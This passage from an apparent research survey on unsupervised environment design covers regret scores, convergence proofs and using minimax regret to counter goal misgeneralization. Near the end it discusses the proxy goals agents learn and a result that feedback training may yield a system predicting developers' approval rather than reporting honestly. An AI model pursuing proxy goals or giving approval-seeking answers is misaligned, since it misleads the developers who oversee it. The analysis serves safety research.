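|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
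| ACCEL, PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

PLR with PVL solved 3% of the key mazes, far fewer than domain randomization, which doesn't select levels. Changing only the score to MNA raised PLR's success rate to 84%. A learned generator is just as sensitive to the score. DEGen with PVL or MaxMC did no better than domain randomization, and usually did worse.

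In Sokoban, MNA lost its advantage, and ACCEL did much better with MaxMC. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard. The paper suggests that MaxMC's preference for easier levels may help here. ACCEL's edits also suit the game, since adding or removing one box changes the difficulty gradually. Learnability, which worked very well in JaxNav, was almost useless in Sokoban, and no score was best in all three environments.

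### Solvable levels that the student never solves

None of these scores reliably identifies a solvable level that the student has never solved. When only success counts, such a level has the maximum possible regret, so the theorem's curator would choose it. But its learnability and MNA scores are zero, and its PVL and MaxMC scores are about zero once the student has learned to expect failure. TRACED's prediction error could still give it a high score, but could do the same for an impossible level.

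A second agent could show that the level is solvable, as in PAIRED, but only if that agent can solve it. PAIRED did extremely poorly when tested in the key mazes, probably because the antagonist trained on the same levels as the protagonist and so hadn't learned to use the key either. Mediratta and colleagues also combined ACCEL's editing with PAIRED's two-agent estimate of regret, but this did worse than ACCEL with PVL in both mazes and BipedalWalker.

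The near-exact regret score of Rutherford and colleagues avoided the problem because they could check directly whether each level was solvable. A program can do this easily on a small map by searching for a path to the goal, but many environments have no such test.

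## 2025: a convergence proof and what it covers

Even if the curator's scores are perfect, the minimax-regret guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that both PAIRED and their own methods rely on this assumption. In 2025, *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, by Nathan Monette and colleagues, gave the first convergence proof for UED. The proof covers a simpler game than the one from 2021, and its guarantee is weaker than an equilibrium.

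### How best replies cycle

Suppose two mazes look alike to the student, but the goal is behind the left door in one and behind the right door in the other. The student can open only one door, and it gets 1 for finding the goal and 0 otherwise. This is matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, the teacher uses both mazes equally often, the student opens each door half the time, and the student's regret is 0.5 on both mazes. The next table shows what happens if the players instead take turns choosing their best reply.

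| Move | Who moves | Goal | Door the student opens | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Left | Left | 0 |
| 1 | Teacher | Right | Left | 1 |
| 2 | Student | Right | Right | 0 |
| 3 | Teacher | Left | Right | 1 |
| 4 | Student | Left | Left | 0 |

Move 4 restores the starting position, so the cycle never ends. The student always commits to one door, which keeps its worst-case regret at 1, twice the minimum.

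Smaller steps don't fix this. Suppose the student opens the left door with probability a and the teacher puts the goal there with probability b. The expected regret is then a + b − 2ab. If they start at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 and follow their gradients simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, the pair (a, b) circles the equilibrium and drifts outward. After 32 steps, b is back near 0.5, but a and the student's worst-case regret have both risen to 0.69. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, write that players in such games generally spiral outward with a fixed step size until they hit the limits of their strategy sets.

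*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that, under a broad family of continuous-time learning rules, play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability.

### The average policy and the last one

Over those 32 steps, a averages 0.501. A student that picked one of its 32 past policies at random before each episode would therefore have a worst-case regret of 0.501, almost the minimum.

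This holds more generally. After n rounds, let h₁ be the total regret the student could have avoided by using the best single policy throughout. Let h₂ be the total regret the teacher could have added by using the best single level throughout. Write Λ̄ for the average of the teacher's distributions. Then

W(average policy) = minπ Regret(π, Λ̄) + (h₁ + h₂)/n ≤ R* + (h₁ + h₂)/n.

Many learning rules keep h₁ and h₂ growing more slowly than n, so the average policy approaches minimax regret even while the players cycle. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a version of this bound for an adversary that changes the weights on groups of prompts. It uses the bound only as a guiding principle, because the bound's conditions do not hold for neural networks. Averages may also fail to converge if the game changes. In *Online Learning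 in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021), Fiez, Sim and colleagues found this for payoffs that vary periodically, even though the equilibrium stays fixed. A changing buffer of levels also alters the game, and can move the equilibrium.

UED methods normally deploy the last policy. Replay lets the student train against many of the teacher's past choices, but the student is still only the latest network. To deploy the average policy, a designer would have to store networks throughout training and pick one at random for each episode.

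There are now good results about the last strategy for games small enough to write down as a table of payoffs. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), each player plays the running average of the strategies that an ordinary learning rule would choose. The rule needs the payoffs against the strategy the opponent's rule just chose, but the opponent played an average instead. If payoffs are linear in the strategies, each player can recover the missing payoffs as n times the payoffs in round n, minus n − 1 times those in round n − 1. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves that in a game with d strategies per player, with high probability, every pair of strategies after about d/ε² rounds (up to logarithmic factors) is within ε of equilibrium.

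*The Harder Path* (2026) defines a weaker property, output convergence, which requires an algorithm to produce near-equilibrium strategies on request but puts no condition on what it plays along the way. A designer may need only this property, since it would be enough for a student that has to be robust only after training. But all these results are for tabular strategies, so they don't cover neural networks.

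### Why the minimax theorem fails for network weights

Under the minimax theorem, the lowest regret the student can guarantee equals the highest regret the teacher can force. The theorem holds in a tabular game because playing each of two policies half the time gives the average of their regrets, but averaging the weights of two networks does not give that average regret.

The theorem requires regret to be convex in the student's weights, and this can fail even for a tiny network. Suppose the network opens the left door with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w₁w₂)) and the goal is on the left. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a probability of 98%, so regret is 0.02. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the probability is 50% and regret is 0.5, but if regret were convex it could be at most 0.02 there. The theorem also requires regret to be concave in the teacher's parameters, and a teacher that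 is a neural network, like PAIRED's adversary, breaks that condition.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a simple example of the consequences. One player picks x to minimize sin(x + y), and the other picks y to maximize it. Whoever moves second can set x + y to any value, so the result is 1 if the maximizer moves second and −1 if the minimizer does. Because these results differ, no fixed pair (x, y) is an equilibrium.

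Randomizing over x and y makes the theorem hold again, provided that the payoff is continuous and the sets of choices are compact. In a UED game, randomizing means using a mixture of networks. Jin and colleagues show that an equally weighted mixture of finitely many networks comes within ε of the best mixture if the payoff has bounded slope. The number of networks in their bound grows slightly faster than 1/ε² and in proportion to the number of the other player's parameters, so it could be very large.

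Monette and colleagues object that the 2020 analysis of PAIRED let the student choose from a finite set of deterministic policies, whereas the algorithm adjusts the weights of a network with a stochastic policy. They consider PAIRED unlikely to reach an equilibrium. The bound W(π) ≤ R* + δ + η from the analysis of the 2021 theorem still holds for any policies a network can represent, but there may be no weights at which the error terms δ and η are both zero.

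### A teacher made of probabilities

Their solution is to leave the student as a neural network and make the teacher as simple as possible. The method, NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), uses a fixed set of N levels. The teacher is a list of probabilities y = (y₁, …, y_N), one for each level. If the student has weights x and score sᵢ(x) on level i, such as its regret there, the game is

minₓ max_y f(x, y), where f(x, y) = Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ(x) − α Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ.

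The last term is a weight α times the entropy of the teacher's distribution over levels. Entropy is 0 if the teacher always shows one level and log N if it shows all N levels equally often, so the teacher gets a bonus for variety.

The bonus gives the teacher a single best reply. Without it, the teacher in the two-door game would always put the goal on the right if a were 0.51 and on the left if a were 0.49. At 0.5, any mixture would be equally good. With the bonus and no other limit on the teacher's probabilities, the best reply makes yᵢ proportional to e^(sᵢ/α). At a = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the teacher puts the goal on the right 60% of the time, and this share falls smoothly to 50% as a approaches 0.5.

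Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of levels using the probabilities y.
2. Estimate the student's score on all N levels.
3. Take one small gradient step to lower f by changing the student's weights.
4. Take one larger gradient step to raise f by changing y, then project the result back onto the valid probabilities.

The teacher needs the projection because a gradient step can produce numbers that don't add up to 1. Suppose y is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the scores are (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and the step size is 0.5. Ignoring the entropy term, the step gives (0.55, 0.75, 0.25), which adds up to 1.55. To get the closest valid distribution, the projection subtracts 0.183 from each number, giving (0.37, 0.57, 0.07) after rounding. If that made a number negative, the projection would set it to zero and adjust the others. Unlike PLR, which uses only the rank of each score, this teacher's update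 depends on the size of the differences between scores.

The unequal step sizes are what stop the cycling. A slow student barely changes between rounds, so the teacher's best reply barely changes either, and the fast teacher can stay close to it. The student then moves almost as if it were descending the function

Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y),

which already includes the teacher's reply. In the two-door game with α = 0.5, Φ is lowest at a = 0.5, and a student that starts at 0.6 moves toward it instead of circling.

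### The convergence theorem

The proof assumes a finite number of levels, episodes of limited length, and bounded states and rewards. It also requires the student's action probabilities to change smoothly with its weights, which holds for many standard networks with smooth activation functions if the weights are bounded. The theorem uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Maximum number of steps in an episode |
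| G | Largest absolute value of any discounted return |
| ζ | Smallest probability the student may give to an action |
| L, K | Limits on how fast the action probabilities, and their slopes, change with the weights |
| ξ | Smallest probability the teacher may give to a level |
| ℓ | Limit on how fast the slopes of f change |
| σ² | Limit on the variance of the gradient estimates from one episode per level |
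| Δ | Φ at the initial weights minus Φ at the optimal weights |
| ε | Target for the length of the gradient of Φ |

The other assumptions determine ℓ:

ℓ = (TG/ζ)(TL² + K + L²/ζ + 2TL) + α/ξ.

Let the student's step size be proportional to α²/ℓ³ and the teacher's to 1/ℓ, and let the number of episodes per level be of order σ²ℓ/(αε²), or 1 if that is larger. Then NCC finds weights x where the gradient of Φ is shorter than ε, within a number of updates of order

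Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε²).

The proof shows that f meets the conditions of an earlier theorem by Lin and colleagues and then applies it. Monette and colleagues print ε⁴ in the second term, but substituting their constants into the earlier theorem gives ε². The printed bound still holds for ε below 1, but it is looser.

### What a nearly stationary policy can still get wrong

A point where the gradient is close to zero is called nearly stationary. It may be the best policy, but it may also be a local optimum or lie on a plateau. Suppose the only level requires the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps, and a separate weight controls each choice. A student that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. The gradient of its regret has a length of about 0.000002, so this student is nearly stationary for any practical ε, even though its regret is almost 1.

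The theorem also applies to some policy reached during training, not necessarily the last one. Lin and colleagues return a policy picked at random from the whole run, and note that in practice people stop when the learning curve levels off. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the last policy to future work. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a bound for the last policy in a related problem, where an adversary chooses the rules by which states change. In that proof, the adversary takes several steps for each step of the policy, and the adversary's error has to shrink from round to round.

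Even a policy that minimizes Φ exactly is not quite a minimax-regret policy, because Φ includes the teacher's entropy bonus, which can be as large as α log N. If ξ is negligible, the policy's worst-case regret on the N levels is at most R* + α log N. The Minigrid experiments with regret used α = 0.032 and N = 4,000, so the bound allows an excess of 0.27 on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. The N levels are also only a sample of the level space, so the student could still fail completely on a solvable maze outside the set.

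The theorem's numbers are also far from those used in practice. The teacher's probabilities add up to 1, so ξ is at most 1/N and ℓ/α is at least N. The ratio of the two step sizes must therefore be at least of order N², or 16 million for 4,000 levels. With α = 0.032, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the number of updates is at least 100 billion, ignoring constant factors. A typical Minigrid run has about 4,400 updates. The bound covers the worst case, so training may need far fewer updates, but the theorem can't explain why a run of ordinary length succeeds.

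### From the proof to the working algorithm

The version of NCC that follows the proof did worse in experiments, so Monette and colleagues relaxed most of its conditions:

| | Proof | Minigrid | XLand-Minigrid | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New levels considered per update | 0 | 256 | 8,192 | 0 |
| Entropy weight α | Fixed, above 0 | 0.032 for regret, 0.05 for learnability | 0 | Starts at 0.05 and shrinks |
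| Teacher's step size divided by the student's | Of order (ℓ/α)² | 5 for regret, 100 for learnability | 100 | 100 |
| Student's updates | Plain gradient steps | PPO | PPO | PPO |

The experiments in all three environments used a buffer of 4,000 levels. Their optimizer adapts the step sizes during training, so the ratios in the table are only nominal. In the first two environments, high-scoring new levels replaced low-scoring ones, as in PLR. In XLand-Minigrid, α was 0, so the teacher no longer had a unique best reply, and the convergence argument depends mainly on that uniqueness.

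The score matters too. The proof covers only scores that make the game zero-sum, which are regret and negative return. Learnability, which is highest for levels the student solves half the time, doesn't qualify: a student can lower it by failing more often. Learnability was also limited to tasks with a pass-or-fail outcome, so the paper introduces a general version for deterministic environments:

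score of a level = (standard deviation of its returns) × (bell curve evaluated at its mean return).

The bell curve is centered on the average return over the whole buffer. It lowers the scores of levels that are unusually easy or hard for the student, because in several environments even levels where the student did very badly had highly variable returns.

### Results in three environments

Regret worked best in Minigrid, the only one of the three environments where the experimenters could compute it exactly. NCC did better than earlier methods on the hand-designed test mazes, though the learning curves overlapped considerably. The difference was much clearer on a test introduced by Rutherford and colleagues, which evaluates each agent on the random solvable levels where it does worst. NCC with regret strongly outperformed every other method on this test, including NCC with learnability.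 With ten training runs per method, this is some of the better evidence that maximizing true regret improves worst-case performance.

It is less clear that the new teacher caused NCC's lead. PLR used MaxMC only because the true regret had not improved its results, so the score alone probably doesn't explain the lead. But NCC's student also had a learning rate four times PLR's and made one pass over each batch of data instead of four.

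In XLand-Minigrid, NCC solved considerably more tasks than earlier methods, but only with learnability as the score, not with PVL. In Craftax, NCC with the general version of learnability outperformed PLR with MaxMC, the strongest earlier UED method there. SFL, which keeps the most learnable levels, did about as well as NCC when it used the same score, so the gain in Craftax seems to come from the score and not from the teacher's gradient steps.

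NCC took 3.5 hours in XLand-Minigrid, compared with 2.8 for PLR and 9.3 for SFL. In Craftax it took 5.6 hours, compared with 3.4 for PLR and 4.5 for SFL.

The theorem covers none of these successes. The Minigrid runs with regret come closest to meeting its conditions, since they used a zero-sum score and a positive α, but they still used a changing buffer and PPO. In the other two environments, the best results came from a score that the theorem excludes.

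### COvolve: an equilibrium over stored policies

Another way around the last-policy problem is to keep the old policies and deploy a mixture of them. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, do this with policies and environments that a language model writes as Python programs. Programs are easy to store and run, so the table game that neural-network training lacks is available here. Each round works as follows:

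1. The language model writes several variations of an earlier policy, and the algorithm keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. Every stored policy plays 100 episodes in every stored environment, which gives a table of success rates.
3. A linear program finds the mixture of policies whose lowest success rate in any stored environment is as high as possible.
4. The language model writes several variations of the newest environment, and the algorithm keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

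For example, suppose an old policy succeeds 100% of the time in environment 1 and 20% in environment 2, while a new policy succeeds 40% and 90% of the time. The best mixture uses the old policy 38% of the time and succeeds 63% of the time in both environments. The new policy alone would succeed only 40% of the time in environment 1.

Apart from noise in the measured success rates, this is an actual equilibrium, but only of the game between the stored programs. It is also based on return instead of regret. The two criteria agree if some policy can succeed every time in each environment, because regret is then 1 minus the success rate. COvolve checks that each environment has a solution, so the difference should be small in its mazes. In its driving simulator, other cars and pedestrians behave partly at random, so even the best policy might sometimes fail.

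COvolve adapts policy space response oracles (PSRO), which alternates between solving the table and adding new strategies. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, PSRO converges to an equilibrium of the full game if it solves each table exactly and every new strategy is an exact best reply to the opponent's current mixture. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) points out that most implementations solve the table only approximately. COvolve solves the table but does not meet the second condition, because its new policy responds only to the newest environment, not to an equilibrium mixture of environments, and is just the best of a few attempts by a language model. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) adapts a similar scheme to minimax regret, for team games where one side has information the other lacks.

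Sygkounas and colleagues tested the mixture on standard environments not used in training. The table gives average scores over two runs, with GPT-5.2 writing the programs.

| Test environment | Latest policy only | All policies equally often | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six connected rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
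| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

In the three mazes, the latest policy was already perfect, so the mixture could not improve on it. The mixture did better in the driving test, but two runs are too few to be confident in a difference of 0.09. Its advantage was clearer in the environments created during training, where the latest policy tended to get worse at earlier environments while the mixture largely kept its performance.

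## 2025: rare training levels that expose a wrongly learned goal

A curator can help even far from an equilibrium by showing the student levels that random sampling would almost never produce. In 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, applied this idea to goal misgeneralization, a safety problem in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

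Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasted learning the wrong goal with the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. An agent with the wrong goal may still avoid obstacles skillfully while heading for the wrong place. DeepMind (2022) pointed out that this can happen even when the reward is correct.

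### Cheese in the corner

In one of the 2025 environments, a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in almost all training mazes, so in those mazes a mouse that has learned to go to the corner earns as much as one that has learned to go to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, the first mouse may run straight to the corner and stay there.

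"Go to the corner" is a substitute goal, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a proxy goal. They divide levels by what happens when a policy pursues the substitute goal perfectly:

- On a harmless level, every policy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the true goal.
- On a separating level, some policy that is best for the substitute goal loses more than a fixed amount C of the true return.

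The second definition says "some policy" because a mouse on its way to the corner may happen to run over the cheese.

### The two theorems

Both theorems assume finitely many levels, states and actions, and a student that sees the whole level. Returns lie between 0 and 1 under either goal. Each training level is either separating or harmless. The share of separating levels is a during training and rises to b afterward.

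The first theorem concerns average return. If a is no larger than ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the substitute goal perfectly after training, and so loses more than bC of the true return on average. The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for both goals on harmless levels. On separating levels, the policy picks a behavior that is best for the substitute goal but loses more than C of the true return. It loses at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss in training is at most a.

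The second theorem applies the paper's guarantee for fully visible levels, where R* is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any distribution of levels, including the one used after training.

The second theorem rules out the failure described in the first if ε is at most bC, even when the substitute goal is unknown.

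The first theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. It also depends on training being inexact, because a student that achieves exactly the highest average return must be optimal on every level with positive probability, however small.

### One level in 10,000

Suppose one training level in 10,000 is separating, and a mouse that seeks the corner loses 0.8 there. By comparison, a mouse that always seeks the cheese but wastes one step loses about 0.001 with the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used.

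| Mouse | Loss on harmless levels | Loss on separating levels | Average loss in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the corner by the shortest route | 0 | 0.8 | 0.00008 | 0.8 |
| Seeks the cheese but wastes one step | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The corner-seeking mouse ranks first by average return, because its average loss is 12.5 times smaller, but last by a wide margin under minimax regret. If all levels after training are separating, it loses 0.8 on average.

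Training on average return also has to be more accurate. To exclude the corner-seeking mouse, its result must be less than 0.00008 from the best possible, compared with less than 0.8 for training on minimax regret. The 0.8 figure would stay the same if separating levels were one in a million. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 on separating levels would require a tolerance of 0.05 for minimax regret and 0.000005 for average return.

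This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of minimax regret, because getting within 0.05 of the best worst case is much harder than getting within 0.05 of the best average. The practical advantage comes from the teacher. If it makes half of the training levels separating, the corner-seeking mouse's average loss rises from 0.00008 to 0.4, which gives the student a much stronger training signal to change. Even a share of one in 800 would make the two mice's average losses equal.

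### Three environments and two estimates of regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments, with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the random levels. They also tried 0% and 100%.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is somewhere other than the corner on separating levels.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are in the same place on harmless levels and in different places on separating ones. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first never gets the cheese.
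- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Harmless levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time. The division is only approximate here, because it depends on where the keys and chests are.

The study compared domain randomization with robust PLR and with ACCEL, which also edits the levels it replays. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point, but could not turn a harmless level into a separating one. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a separating level, but only after the random generator had produced the first.

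Each replay method used two estimates of regret. One subtracts the student's current average return from the highest return it has achieved on the level. The other replaces that highest return with the best possible one, which a program calculates by finding shortest paths. For Keys and Chests, the program checks 21,600 possible collection orders on each level. Few real environments would allow this calculation, so the second estimate shows what the methods could do if regret could be measured exactly.

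All methods learned from the same number of steps, 200 million in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests. At the settings used, robust PLR and ACCEL played about three steps for every step they learned from.

### Where each method failed

After training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent on 256 levels from the generator of separating levels.

| Environment | Share of separating levels that domain randomization needed | Results with replay |
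|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All methods worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Methods worked at shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at far lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share of separating levels tested, down to one level in 100,000, and failed only when there were none. Every other replay method began to fail below some share. Robust PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the replay methods.

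The agents failed because of goal misgeneralization, not general incompetence. They did well on harmless levels, and on separating levels they often reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

As intended, the curators replayed separating levels more often than the random generator produced them, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret. When there are only three chests, the student seldom opens many by luck, so its best past return is far below what is possible, and the estimate understates how useful the separating levels are. ACCEL did even worse than robust PLR here because it also made copies of the wrong levels.

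Extra steps don't explain replay's advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps, 2.5 times as many as a replay method plays in a normal run. When 0.1% of training levels exposed the wrong goal, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing. When the share was lower, it still did worse than most replay methods did after learning from 200 million steps.

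Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret did not work. In Cheese in the Corner, the curator filled about 80% of its buffer with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18% among the harmless random mazes. The resulting agents performed poorly even on harmless levels.

In one test on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, some agents that did well overall still failed at particular positions. The second theorem rules out such failures at minimax regret, so these agents had not reached it.

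### Separating levels have to be available

If no training level separates the goals, choosing among those levels cannot help. When the share of levels that separate them was zero, robust PLR and the main version of ACCEL both failed. ACCEL succeeded at a share of zero when its edits could also move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. The designer then has to include the right kind of edit, but does not have to know which substitute goal the student might learn.

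Agents can sometimes learn the right goal even when the separating levels don't cover every case. In another experiment, the generator placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner on separating levels, while the test placed it anywhere in the maze. Replay methods sometimes produced agents that found it, while domain randomization did poorly for every size of square. The theorem doesn't guarantee the replay methods' success here, because it covers only levels that the teacher can choose.

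The curator also has to identify separating levels when it draws them. If one level in 10,000 is separating, a robust PLR run in Cheese in the Corner draws about 310 of them among about 3.1 million fresh levels. But if the mouse always misses the cheese, the estimate based on past returns is zero, as it is on any level the student has never solved. That estimate therefore depends on the mouse sometimes finding the cheese by accident, which is more likely before it has fully learned the wrong goal.

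Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to become more effective as AI systems improve, since a more capable teacher would be better at finding or building rare levels. But the results in Keys and Chests suggest that better search is not enough, because ACCEL's greater flexibility made things worse when its regret estimate was biased.

### The reward has to be right on rare levels

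The theorems also assume that the reward favors the true goal on separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. Minimax regret would then amplify the mistake. Suppose a programming error on one level in 10,000 rewards the mouse for standing in the corner instead of reaching the cheese. The error would have little effect under domain randomization. Under minimax regret, however, a mouse that correctly seeks the cheese would have high measured regret on those levels, so the curator would keep replaying them until the mouse learned to go to the corner there.

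Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a case in which the designer cannot supply the right reward. Developers want an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about facts they can't observe, but they can reward only answers they judge to be true. An honest system and one that predicts the developers' judgment give the same answers wherever that judgment is correct. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct. Minimax regret can't avoid this problem, because a system that always gives the answer the developers would approve has no regret under their feedback. On a level where their judgment is wrong, the honest system would have high regret.

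### Which goal the student learns first

The first theorem doesn't account for what a neural network tends to learn, but those tendencies affected the results. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, the student's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input marked each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Repeating the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the replay methods. The shares in the table therefore depend partly on how the input represented the levels.

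In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied these tendencies in more than 100 training sequences. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then usually trained them to reach a different one. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, shape usually mattered more than color. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. Brown and Young did not test regret-based teachers, but their results suggest that levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one may be more useful early in training, before the student has settled on the wrong one.

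An agent can also learn a wrong goal on the way to learning the right one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a grid world where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. This fits their theory that training moves from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret.

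About two-thirds of the episodes in that experiment could separate the goals, so the agent had a strong incentive to leave the second stage. In the example with one separating level in 10,000, leaving that stage would improve the average return by only 0.00008. A curator that replays separating levels strengthens the incentive, but it may still have to train the student long enough to get past the simpler goal.

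### Regret does not measure harm

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, discuss the 2025 paper as one of several that measure performance against the best possible policy. They object that such measures can't distinguish a missed benefit from actual damage. They propose comparing the result of deploying an agent with the result of not deploying it. The agent is harmful if deploying it gives a worse result, and they measure the harm by how far the result falls toward the value of a world unrelated to human preferences.

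In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that ignores the cheese gets a return of 0, the same as having no mouse. Its regret may be close to 1, but it has done no damage. In another environment, the same regret could mean the agent destroyed something valuable. A regret bound can rule out harm only if the designer also knows how much better the best policy is than having no agent. If the difference is at least 0.3 on every level, for example, a student with a worst-case regret below 0.3 is always better than no agent.
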